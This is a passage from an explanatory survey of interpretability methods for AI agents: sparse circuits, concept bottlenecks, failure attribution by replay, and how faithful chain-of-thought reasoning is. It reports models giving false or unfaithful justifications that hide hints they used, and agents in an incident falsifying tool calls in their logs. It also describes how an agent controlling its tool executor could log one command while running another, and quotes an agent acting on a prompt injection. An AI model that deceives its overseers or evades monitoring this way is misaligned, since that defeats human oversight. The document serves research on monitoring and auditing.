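A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one explanation that holds for all text.

They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote up to 100 short descriptions, each as a small piece of code, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a description $f$, they restored the weight only where $f$ applies and measured how much of the damage this undid:

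$$\text{recovery}(f) = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_f}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss. A good description recovers at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It may apply to no more than half the text, since otherwise "always" would pass.

| Model | Weights explained, same text | Weights explained reliably on new text |
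|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared in tests on new text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on predictions had reliable explanations. Changing which language model wrote the descriptions moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking.

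So most nonzero weights still have no such explanation, even in the sparse models. Some may have one that the method cannot express, since its descriptions mostly concern the current word and its neighbours. The method also identifies only when a weight matters, such as at the word "import", and not what the network does with it there.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

In a concept-bottleneck model, a person chooses in advance the concepts used to explain its predictions. The model first estimates which of these concepts are present in the input, then uses those estimates to make its prediction. Someone can inspect the estimates, change one, and see how the prediction changes.

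*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, which is probably the largest language model of this kind so far. It has about 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts, from broad subjects such as law to details of style. The developers had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into these concepts, and trained another model to label the training text.

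Most of Steerling is a fairly ordinary transformer. Just before the output, a concept module splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score of each possible next token is a linear function of $h$, so it also splits exactly into three contributions. If an assistant built this way wrote `pay`, its program could list how many points of that token's score came from "invoice", how many from "overdue debt", and how many from unnamed parts.

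On standard benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the concept module had a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale, and larger models sent more of each prediction through concepts. If those trends hold, this kind of readability has a far smaller penalty than weight sparsity. But it explains much less of the model, because the module covers only the last step, from concepts to token. The layers that decide which concepts are present are as hard to interpret as those in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

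### Information that goes round the names

The equation for $h$ holds no matter how little the named concepts contribute, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. A model could put everything useful into $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$, and the breakdown would still be exact. Madsen and colleagues discuss this risk, along with leakage, in which a concept carries more information than its name suggests (a "sports" concept might also encode gender). During training, they randomly drop $\varepsilon$, penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and sometimes replace the model's concept estimates with the correct labels.

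*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model's release, objects that training concepts to match labels could make a model look readable even if the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Editing the concepts is one way to test whether they do. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using such edits to repair a model. An auditor would find the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppress them while the model runs.

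An outside test of such edits went badly. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling 400 short medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. For each kind of hazard, they edited the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between cases the model had caught and cases it had missed. The table covers the hazards in cases written by a physician.

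| Edit | Missed hazards now caught (of 85) | Caught hazards now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts raised to a high value from successful cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Editing the relevant concepts did no better than editing random ones. Raising the hazard concepts had almost the same effect as removing them, which is hard to explain if these concepts drive the answer. Basu and colleagues suggest that the information reaches the output by other routes. They point out that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the remaining 0.08% of some 33,700 concepts is about 27, which could be enough for a short medical case.

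Steerling also did very badly at the task before any edits, flagging 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. It may therefore have had little knowledge of the hazards for an edit to bring out. A fairer test would use a task the model does well and check whether editing a concept changes the answer in the expected direction. For now, the study is a good reason not to rely on concept edits as a safety control without comparing them with random edits.

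### What an agent would gain

If the invoice assistant ran on a sparse transformer, an investigator could trace the connections back from the token where it wrote `pay`. They might find that nothing in the circuit compares the account number with the supplier's usual one. They could also look for weaknesses in advance. A signal that the model averages over its context, like the one for brackets, would fade as a run gets longer, so at step sixty the assistant might start ignoring an early instruction that it had followed at step three.

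A concept bottleneck would be more useful to the program around the model. Before carrying out a payment, the program could check whether a concept such as "fraud" was active, or whether most of the score for `pay` came from unnamed parts. If either was true, it could ask a person. This only requires the readings to be informative, which is easier than making edits work. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using a model's internal signals to flag likely errors for human review instead of correcting them automatically.

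None of the experiments described above ran a readable model in a loop with tools. Gao and colleagues tested choices between two tokens, and Basu and colleagues tested single answers. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports steering tests of another readable design at 1.3 billion parameters. A language model judged whether passages moved towards subjects such as war or religion and stayed fluent. These tests give little evidence about whether an edit can stop an agent from taking an action, such as making a payment.

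The main obstacle is limited capability. The sparse models handle only Python, and the assistant's standing instructions and tool descriptions could fill their 256-token context before any email arrived. Steerling is much closer to a usable agent, but it scores somewhat below ordinary models of its size. Qwen3-8B's poor recovery from its own errors suggests that those ordinary models are already weak agents.

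An agent's decisions may also need much larger circuits than handling quotation marks does. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), the forum post announcing the sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

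Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, which is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking, and use it to study that behaviour in a capable dense model. This would leave the agent's own model unchanged. For the assistant, it might mean a sparse model that covers only the choice between paying and asking for approval. Its circuits would need the same checks as any others, because a pruning procedure that can find a circuit for a nonsense task could also find a reassuring but misleading circuit for payments.

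## Finding the step that caused a failed run

An investigator who wants to study the computation behind a wrong payment first has to find the step at which the assistant went wrong. That step often comes well before anyone could see a problem. Suppose the invoice assistant also has tools for keeping notes, looking up suppliers and asking the user for approval. A user asks it to pay Harlow Paper's latest invoice, and the run fails:

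| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the mailbox for "Harlow Paper" | 40 emails |
| 2 | Search for "Harlow Paper invoice" | Invoices 398 (February) and 417 (March) |
| 3 | Open invoice 398 | Amount and account number |
| 4 | Save both to its notes | Saved |
| 5 | Look up Harlow Paper in the supplier list | Account number matches |
| 6 | Search for payment reminders | None |
| 7 | Ask the user to approve the payment | User approves without checking the invoice number |
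| 8 | Call `pay` | Bank refuses it as a duplicate of an earlier payment |
| 9 | Tell the user that the latest invoice is already paid | Run ends, and invoice 417 is still unpaid |

The fault shows at step 8, but the assistant chose the wrong file at step 3.

### Decisive errors

Finding such a step is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal target, the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that results when a correct action replaces the mistake at step $t$. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction turns failure into success:

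$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

If the assistant had opened invoice 417 at step 3, it would have saved the right amount, asked for approval of the right payment and made it. Opening invoice 417 at step 8 instead of calling `pay` might also have made the run succeed. Step 3 is the decisive error because it is the earlier of the two.

The definition depends on what counts as a mistake. At step 2, a search for March invoices would have returned only invoice 417, and that could also have prevented the failure. Most people wouldn't call the broader search a mistake, but that is a judgement that experiments can't settle.

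Which step counts as the decisive error also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are adjusted to be correct too. Taken literally, this could make a harmless mistake at step 1 the decisive error, since any run succeeds once every later step is correct. Letting the same agent continue on its own after the correction avoids this problem.

### Why one replay settles little

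The direct test is to restore everything to the moment before step 3, make the assistant open invoice 417, and let it continue. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent made a typo in an error message at turn 6 and failed a hidden test. When the researchers' program sampled a slightly different edit from the same point, without the typo, the agent passed.

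A single success like this could be luck, because the model draws its outputs at random. The invoice assistant might succeed half the time from step 3 without any correction. If the true success rate is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ replays is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

for 30 replays at a 50% success rate. Fifteen successes in 30 replays are therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

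The investigator also needs replays with the original action, to see how often the agent recovers without help. With 30 replays of each kind, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Testing every step of a 29-step run with 30 replays each takes 870 runs, even without these controls. And if none of the 29 steps mattered, one or two would still be likely to appear significant at the usual 5% level.

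It is cheaper to have someone name a suspect and test only that step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this into a benchmark for the models that make the diagnosis. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop's back office, then picks one step $t$ and one replacement action $a'$. A program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. The score is

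$$\frac{\text{successes with } a'}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with } a_t}{5},$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's original action and the agent continues five times from each of the two actions. The second term works like a placebo in a drug trial, because it subtracts the successes the agent would have had anyway.

The 62 failed runs had 66 steps on average. The highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the runs could not be repaired by any of the models.

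Five replays are very few, but Canale and Soulis kept only failures from which the agent, without help, recovered in at most 20% of replays (3.5% on average). This makes the scores less noisy, but it leaves out runs that could easily have either succeeded or failed, which take the most replays to diagnose.

A repair can also work at a step that didn't cause the failure, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. In the invoice run, opening the right file at step 7 might score as well as opening it at step 3.

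Skill at diagnosis also doesn't guarantee that a model can prevent failures. In another part of the study, models watched runs unfold and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five models at intervening during them, scoring 14.5 points lower than when it diagnosed the same runs afterward.

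### When the world cannot be reset

The simulated shop always responds the same way, and the program checks that each replayed result matches the original byte for byte. In a real office, a replay may get different results. By the time someone investigates the invoice run, Harlow Paper may have sent an April invoice, so the "latest" one would be a different file. The user who approved the payment at step 7 now knows about the error and would probably look more closely. If the bank had accepted the payment, replaying the run wouldn't bring the money back, and a careless replay could send it again.

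The investigator can give the agent recorded results instead of calling the real tools, but only while the agent makes the same calls as before. Once the agent opens invoice 417, the transcript of the failed run contains no result for that call. The replay therefore needs a copy of the mailbox as it was at the time, a simulated bank, and a stand-in for the user.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that even a simulated world can be hard to restore. They saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed program in place of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed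 20% of the time.

The snapshots didn't save the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after a restart. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another would never have revealed the problem, nor would comparing final results, which were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to replay the unedited run first and report how often it matches the original. Their test didn't use a model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real agent.

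They also warn against correcting the agent's history without undoing the mistake's other effects. If an investigator edits the transcript so that the assistant appears to have opened invoice 417, but its notes still hold the amount from invoice 398, the replay tests a situation that could not have arisen. The effects of earlier mistakes can be large. In one study they cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct codebase, but 36.5% when each repair had to build on the results of earlier ones.

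### Asking a model to read the transcript

Because replay takes a lot of computation, much of the research uses a language model to read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure. To test this approach, Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

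Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting, mostly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole transcript at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split it in two and kept the half it judged to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, while going step by step was usually best for identifying the step. The best accuracy for steps was only 14.2%, and on transcripts of 93 to 130 steps all three methods came close to zero. Other models of that year also struggled. In *AgenTracer* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right step in fewer than 10% of the longer, hand-crafted cases.

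Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues revisited the benchmark in October 2026 in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The benchmark's short transcripts average 9 steps and its long ones 29.

| Model | Right step, short transcripts | Right step, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
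| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

Judging by the percentages, the test sets contained only about 63 short and 28 long transcripts. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long ones is therefore a single transcript, and its score of 39.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 58%. Even so, the best current models seem to miss the labelled step in about half of short transcripts and more than half of long ones.

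Some of these misses may be close enough to be useful. In one test in *DeFA* (2026), a model reading step by step found the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When cases and came within three steps in 60.9%. But a margin of three steps on either side can cover seven steps, which is most of a nine-step transcript.

Other misses may reflect problems with the labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that step labels are often ambiguous and can require expert knowledge of the task. A model gets no credit for naming a different step, even if a correction there would also have worked.

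Labels can also make a diagnosis look better than it is. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. On failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay, the same approach did little better than chance. In ReplayRCA, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

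Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs, each with a known cause, according to *ReCast* (2026). Each was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. Inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own, so success on this benchmark may not carry over to ordinary failures.

### Probes and grafting

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model that names the wrong step might still encode the right one. They tested seven small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

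They ran each transcript through a model and recorded the activations at the last token of every step. Using labelled runs, they then trained linear probes to distinguish the decisive step from the others, with a separate probe at each of two places in every layer. A probe gives step $k$ the score

$$s(x_k) = w^\top \hat{x}_k + b,$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the rescaled activation vector and training sets $w$ and $b$. On a new transcript, the step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

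Probes don't change what a model writes, so the researchers developed a second method, called grafting, which works in three stages.

1. They looked for "locator" heads, which are attention heads that put most of their attention on the decisive step when the model is about to answer. They ranked heads by how often this happened in labelled training runs and kept up to five.
2. They looked for "writer" heads, whose outputs contribute most directly to the step number the model writes, whether or not that number is right. Again they kept up to five.
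3. On a new transcript, each locator head votes for the step it attends to most. The program then adds a vector to the writer heads' activations that pushes the model towards writing the winning step number.

The table gives the range across the seven models, using the best of three prompts for each.

| Method | Right step, short transcripts | Right step, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 11% to 24% | 4% to 18% |
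| Probe | 37% to 48% | 18% to 29% |
| Grafting | 22% to 38% | 11% to 29% |

Probes and grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning that they encode the failing step but don't report it.

The consistency across models is encouraging, but some of the gains are tiny. On the long transcripts, grafting raised the largest Qwen model's score from about two correct answers out of 28 to three. All the models were also tested on the same few transcripts, so the seven results are not independent.

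A bigger problem is that the probes learned from labelled examples, while the prompted models had only a description of the task. A probe may have learned to do the task instead of uncovering an answer already present in the model. It could have learned where in a transcript this benchmark's errors tend to occur, or which kinds of step usually contain them. Comparing the probes with a rule that guesses from position alone would help rule this out, but the study doesn't do this. Giving the prompted models labelled examples would also make the comparison between them and the probes fairer.

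Grafting needs no label for the transcript it is diagnosing, but the researchers used labels to choose the locator heads. The intervention also pushes the model towards whichever step those heads vote for, so a right answer may reflect the vote more than the model's own ability to report the step. It would be useful to know how accurate the vote is by itself, since ordinary code could print the winning step without changing any activations.

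For debugging an agent, a large model with a plain prompt is still at least as good as a probe. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the short transcripts, compared with 48% for the best probe, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones, compared with 29%. Probes might be more useful if they also improved the large models, but the researchers could not test this because they had no access to those models' activations.

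### Tracing an action to earlier text

Failure attribution applies only to runs that fail, yet an agent can do the right thing for a bad reason. If the assistant always opens the first file in a list, it will pay the right invoice whenever the latest one happens to be on top. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the parts of the history that made an action likely, whether or not the run failed.

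They divide the history into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, such as a user's message, a tool result or a written thought. They then reveal these to the model one at a time and calculate the probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. The gain from component $i$ is

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the log-probability of the assistant's `pay` call is −15 before the text of invoice 398 appears and −6 afterwards. The gain of 9 means the text made that exact call about 8,000 times as likely ($e^9 \approx 8{,}100$). Part of this gain is trivial, because the model was unlikely to guess the amount and account number without seeing the file. To find out why the assistant opened invoice 398, one would have to apply the method to the call at step 3.

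Within a component that scores highly, the method ranks sentences. It adds the loss in log-probability when a sentence $s$ is removed from the context $C$ to the log-probability with that sentence alone, relative to the full context. The terms for the full context cancel, leaving

$$\phi(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

A sentence therefore scores highly if the action is much more likely given only that sentence than given everything except it. The score could understate the importance of two sentences that matter only together.

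Each of these scores comes from running a fixed text through the model, so there is no need to repeat a whole run dozens of times to average out chance. The method shows whether a piece of text made one particular action more likely, but unlike replay, it doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded without that text. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

In one case, a financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal. A user reported buying an expensive laptop against its advice and earning back 800 dollars with it. When the user later asked about a 1,000-dollar chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The method gave its highest score to the user's report about the laptop, and the sentence about the 800 dollars scored highest within that report. This suggests that the assistant had generalised too far from one good outcome.

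In another case, an agent moved a delivery from a front door to a garage after a user reported heavy rain. The top-scoring sentences were its stored entries for a high risk level and heavy rain. The action was right, and it was based on the text the agent had been instructed to use.

Overall, human annotators had marked the method's top-ranked sentence in 94.4% of tests, compared with 83.3% for a simpler method that removes each sentence in turn. But the tests used only nine runs, and the researchers designed eight of them. The annotators marked sentences they thought had probably influenced the agent, so the test measures agreement with human expectations. People who expect an agent to react to rain will mark the sentence about rain whether or not the model used it. Deleting the top-ranked sentence and running the agent again would be a stronger check.

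People can misjudge which step caused a failure. In a study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own thoughts and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it. Someone who looked only at the claim's content would miss the effect of its apparent source.

### Patterns across many runs

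Feature attribution, which scores inputs by their influence on an output, is well established for models that make a single prediction. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared it with diagnosis from transcripts. They had GPT-5 read 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and flag six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task.

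The agent was flagged as having lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Incorrect tool use, however, was flagged more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Someone who saw such an error in a failed transcript might well blame it for the failure, though agents often made the same error and succeeded.

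For feature attribution, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the six flags. They used SHAP, a standard method, to measure how much each flag contributed to the model's predictions. Agreement with the user's intent, state tracking and correct tool use contributed most. The researchers conclude that feature attribution can reveal patterns across many runs but cannot locate the error in a particular run.

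The experiment's result was almost inevitable, because SHAP received only six yes-or-no flags per run, with no information about steps, and it explained the statistical model's predictions rather than the agent's decisions. Qian and colleagues apply a form of feature attribution to the agent's own model, and it identifies particular steps and sentences. The comparison is therefore better evidence about what a summary of a run leaves out than about feature attribution in general.

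The transcript diagnosis has weaknesses too. The flags come from another language model and show only what tends to accompany failure. The percentages fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but the paper reports 22 and 28. On a second benchmark, only 2 of 33 runs succeeded, which is too few to compare successes with failures.

### What a record must contain

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend storing each explanation together with the evidence for it and the results of any checks, such as a replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp specify what the replay itself must restore. For an agent like the invoice assistant, these requirements come to roughly the following:

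- the exact text the model received at each step, after any cutting or summarising by the scaffold
- the versions of the model, scaffold and tools, and the settings for random sampling
- every tool call with its arguments, complete result and time
- copies of the files, databases and notes the agent could read or change, as they were before the step in question
- the state of running programs, including their position in any sequence of random numbers
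- the approvals and other messages that people sent during the run.

An ordinary transcript contains perhaps half of this information. It usually shows that the assistant opened invoice 398, but not what was in invoice 417, which we would need to replay the run with the correction.

The model may be the hardest part to preserve. Many companies use models that run on a provider's servers, where the provider can change or withdraw them. These models can also give different answers to identical inputs, even at temperature 0, as Jing found when asking models to approve actions, so an investigator has to compare success rates over many replays instead of reproducing one run exactly. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and to have complete transcripts or environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent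 root-cause investigations*.

Large incidents make it harder both to read the records and to trust them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident involving about 1,200 agents and had to leave much of the reading to error-prone AI agents. Some transcripts were also incomplete or contained tool calls that the agents in the incident had falsified. Jing's design for privileged agents keeps the log out of the agent's reach. The program that carries out the tool calls needs the same protection, because an agent that controls it can run one command while the log shows another.

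## Using the agent's written reasoning as an explanation

Much of a transcript is the model's own explanation of what it is doing. Most current models write out reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. For example, before the invoice assistant opened invoice 398, it might have written "398 comes first in the list, so it must be the latest." If that sentence describes what led to the choice, sorting the search results by date would fix the problem, but if the model chose 398 for some other reason, sorting them may change nothing.

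### The argument from readable text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the optimistic case in an essay from the days of GPT-4. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants were language agents, each with a written backstory, a growing list of memories and a written plan for the day. The argument has three premises:

1. A language agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in ordinary language.
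2. These sentences drive its behaviour, because the program passes them to the model when there is something to decide.
3. People can read the sentences.

People can therefore learn such an agent's goals by reading its files. They can steer it by adding sentences, such as an instruction not to harm anyone, and disable it if a plan looks dangerous. Using one set of illustrative numbers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini calculated that this would cut the chance that human-level AI ends in a catastrophic loss of control from about 10% to 0.05%. With more cautious numbers, the chance fell to 1.9%.

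The first premise holds for the invoice assistant's request, notes and plan, but not for habits it picked up in training, such as preferring the first item in a list. The third holds at least for short runs. The second is doubtful, because the scaffold, the program around the model, can guarantee that a sentence reaches the model but not that the sentence affects what the model does next.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network itself is hard to interpret, but they reply that human brains are too, and we still explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. This comparison helps only if the agent's stored sentences work like beliefs and desires, so that changing the sentences would change how the agent acts. They expected that if GPT-4 listed the pros and cons of a plan, the list would match the way its plans varied with circumstances, but they report no test of this in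 the essay.

It does discuss one piece of contrary evidence, now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because the prompt was biased towards it, without mentioning the bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the model inside an agent would not get biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make these mistakes when they tried it. The first reply is weaker now, because agents spend much of their time reading emails, web pages and users' opinions. Later tests on models newer than GPT-4 have gone against the second.

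### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning it could do without

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be informative. The model may need to write out its reasoning to solve the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

Information inside a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Once the last layer has finished, a result can get back to the first layer only as a written token. A network with 80 layers can therefore carry out roughly 80 operations that each depend on the one before, before it has to write something down. For longer calculations, it must write intermediate results in the text, which serves as working memory.

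If the assistant has to add up forty discounted items and subtract a credit note, it probably uses its written subtotals to get the answer. Choosing between a February and a March invoice takes far fewer steps, so the network could make that choice before it writes any reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues add that even when written reasoning is necessary, people may not understand it, and it may leave out something relevant. They expect current models to use words in their ordinary sense because these models learned from human writing.

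Fewer tasks now require written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well models solve maths problems without writing out their reasoning. The time horizon, measured by how long the problems take people, was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. Hardly any single step of the invoice task would take a bookkeeper half an hour, so a model like Astra might need no written reasoning for most steps, though results on maths problems may not carry over to office work.

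### Planting a hint

One way to test written reasoning is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions along with hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

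At such rates, silence is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint swayed the model, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. If the model mentions hints it uses 25% of the time and never claims to have used one it ignored, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43.$$

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning that they had used the hints.

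A model can leave out a hint without inventing its reasons, though. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A model that sees "the answer is B" may look harder for arguments in favour of B, and those arguments may then actually lead it to B. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Reading such reasoning would not reveal the hint that prompted it, but editing the reasoning could still change the answer.

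OpenAI includes planted-change tests in its evaluations of its newer models. A second model reads the first one's reasoning and judges whether the change made a difference. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an independent-looking rationale. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the answer sometimes contained a better explanation than the reasoning.

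Similar tests on agents with tools can vary the evidence itself. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and scaffold on tasks such as investigating a case before acting on it. When the researchers withheld the decisive evidence, agents sometimes acted anyway. They reacted more when a requester contradicted the evidence than when it was missing. A similar test of the invoice assistant would withhold the result of the supplier lookup and check whether the assistant still pays. If it does, its payments probably didn't depend on its stated reason, "the account matches our records".

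### Changing the reasoning itself

The second premise is about what the text does, so the more direct test is to change the text. If $r$ is the original reasoning, $r'$ an altered version and $a$ the action, the effect of the change is

$$p(a \mid r) - p(a \mid r').$$

As with replays of whole runs, an investigator needs many draws for each version, and a control such as a harmless rewording.

The crudest test is to delete the reasoning and make the model act immediately. If it nearly always takes the same action, it didn't need the reasoning. It might still have used the reasoning when it was there, so deletion is a better test of whether the model needs the reasoning than of whether the reasoning influences its actions.

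Editing an agent's written reasoning tests whether that reasoning influences its decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) ran this test on agents moving through a grid world and worked out their preferences among moves at every point in the reasoning. Edits to the text strongly redirected these preferences, much more than edits to an internal signal that predicted how decisive the agent was. This supports the second premise. But the preferences also settled well before the reasoning ended, which suggests that the later sentences mostly accompanied a choice the agent had already made.

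A robot controller gave nearly the opposite result. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a few lines of reasoning before each short sequence of movements. The researchers inverted what the model had written about its next action, such as whether the gripper should close on an object. The gripper's approach changed by an average of 0.1 mm, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the gripper command differed from the original in 18.8% of the edited sequences. Gibberish had a larger effect on both measures, so the controller seems to have reacted more to the strangeness of the text than to its meaning. DeepThinkVLA's developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, partly to make its actions depend more on its reasoning.

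The two systems differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed. Neither the grid-world result nor the robot's necessarily holds for an agent that handles invoices.

Edits have a weakness of their own. A model may obey a sentence that someone else put into its reasoning even though its own sentence there had made no difference. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write the alternatives. The investigator cuts the transcript just before the sentence in question and has the model continue from there many times. Take the sentence "398 comes first in the list, so it must be the latest", and suppose 100 continuations come out as follows:

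| | Opens 398 when it makes this claim | Opens 398 when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
| Outcome B | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 |

In outcome A the model opens 398 nine times in ten either way, so the claim made no visible difference. Outcome B suggests that the claim matters but doesn't prove it, because the network may have selected 398 before producing the claim, and that earlier selection may have led to both the claim and the final choice. An edit can rule this out because the investigator, not the model, decides which sentence appears, so the two methods work best together.

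*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for such early decisions in agents that use tools. The researchers find an internal signal associated with a decision, such as calling a tool, then suppress or inject it and see how the reasoning changes. If the model then argues for the injected decision, the decision is shaping its arguments.

### A safety tool that may not last

Written reasoning can be useful even if no one has shown that it is a complete explanation. A monitor, usually another language model, can read it and flag problems before the agent acts. Korbak and colleagues note that models often say outright when they are about to misbehave or have fallen for a prompt injection. One of their examples is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which would be useful to someone guarding the `pay` tool.

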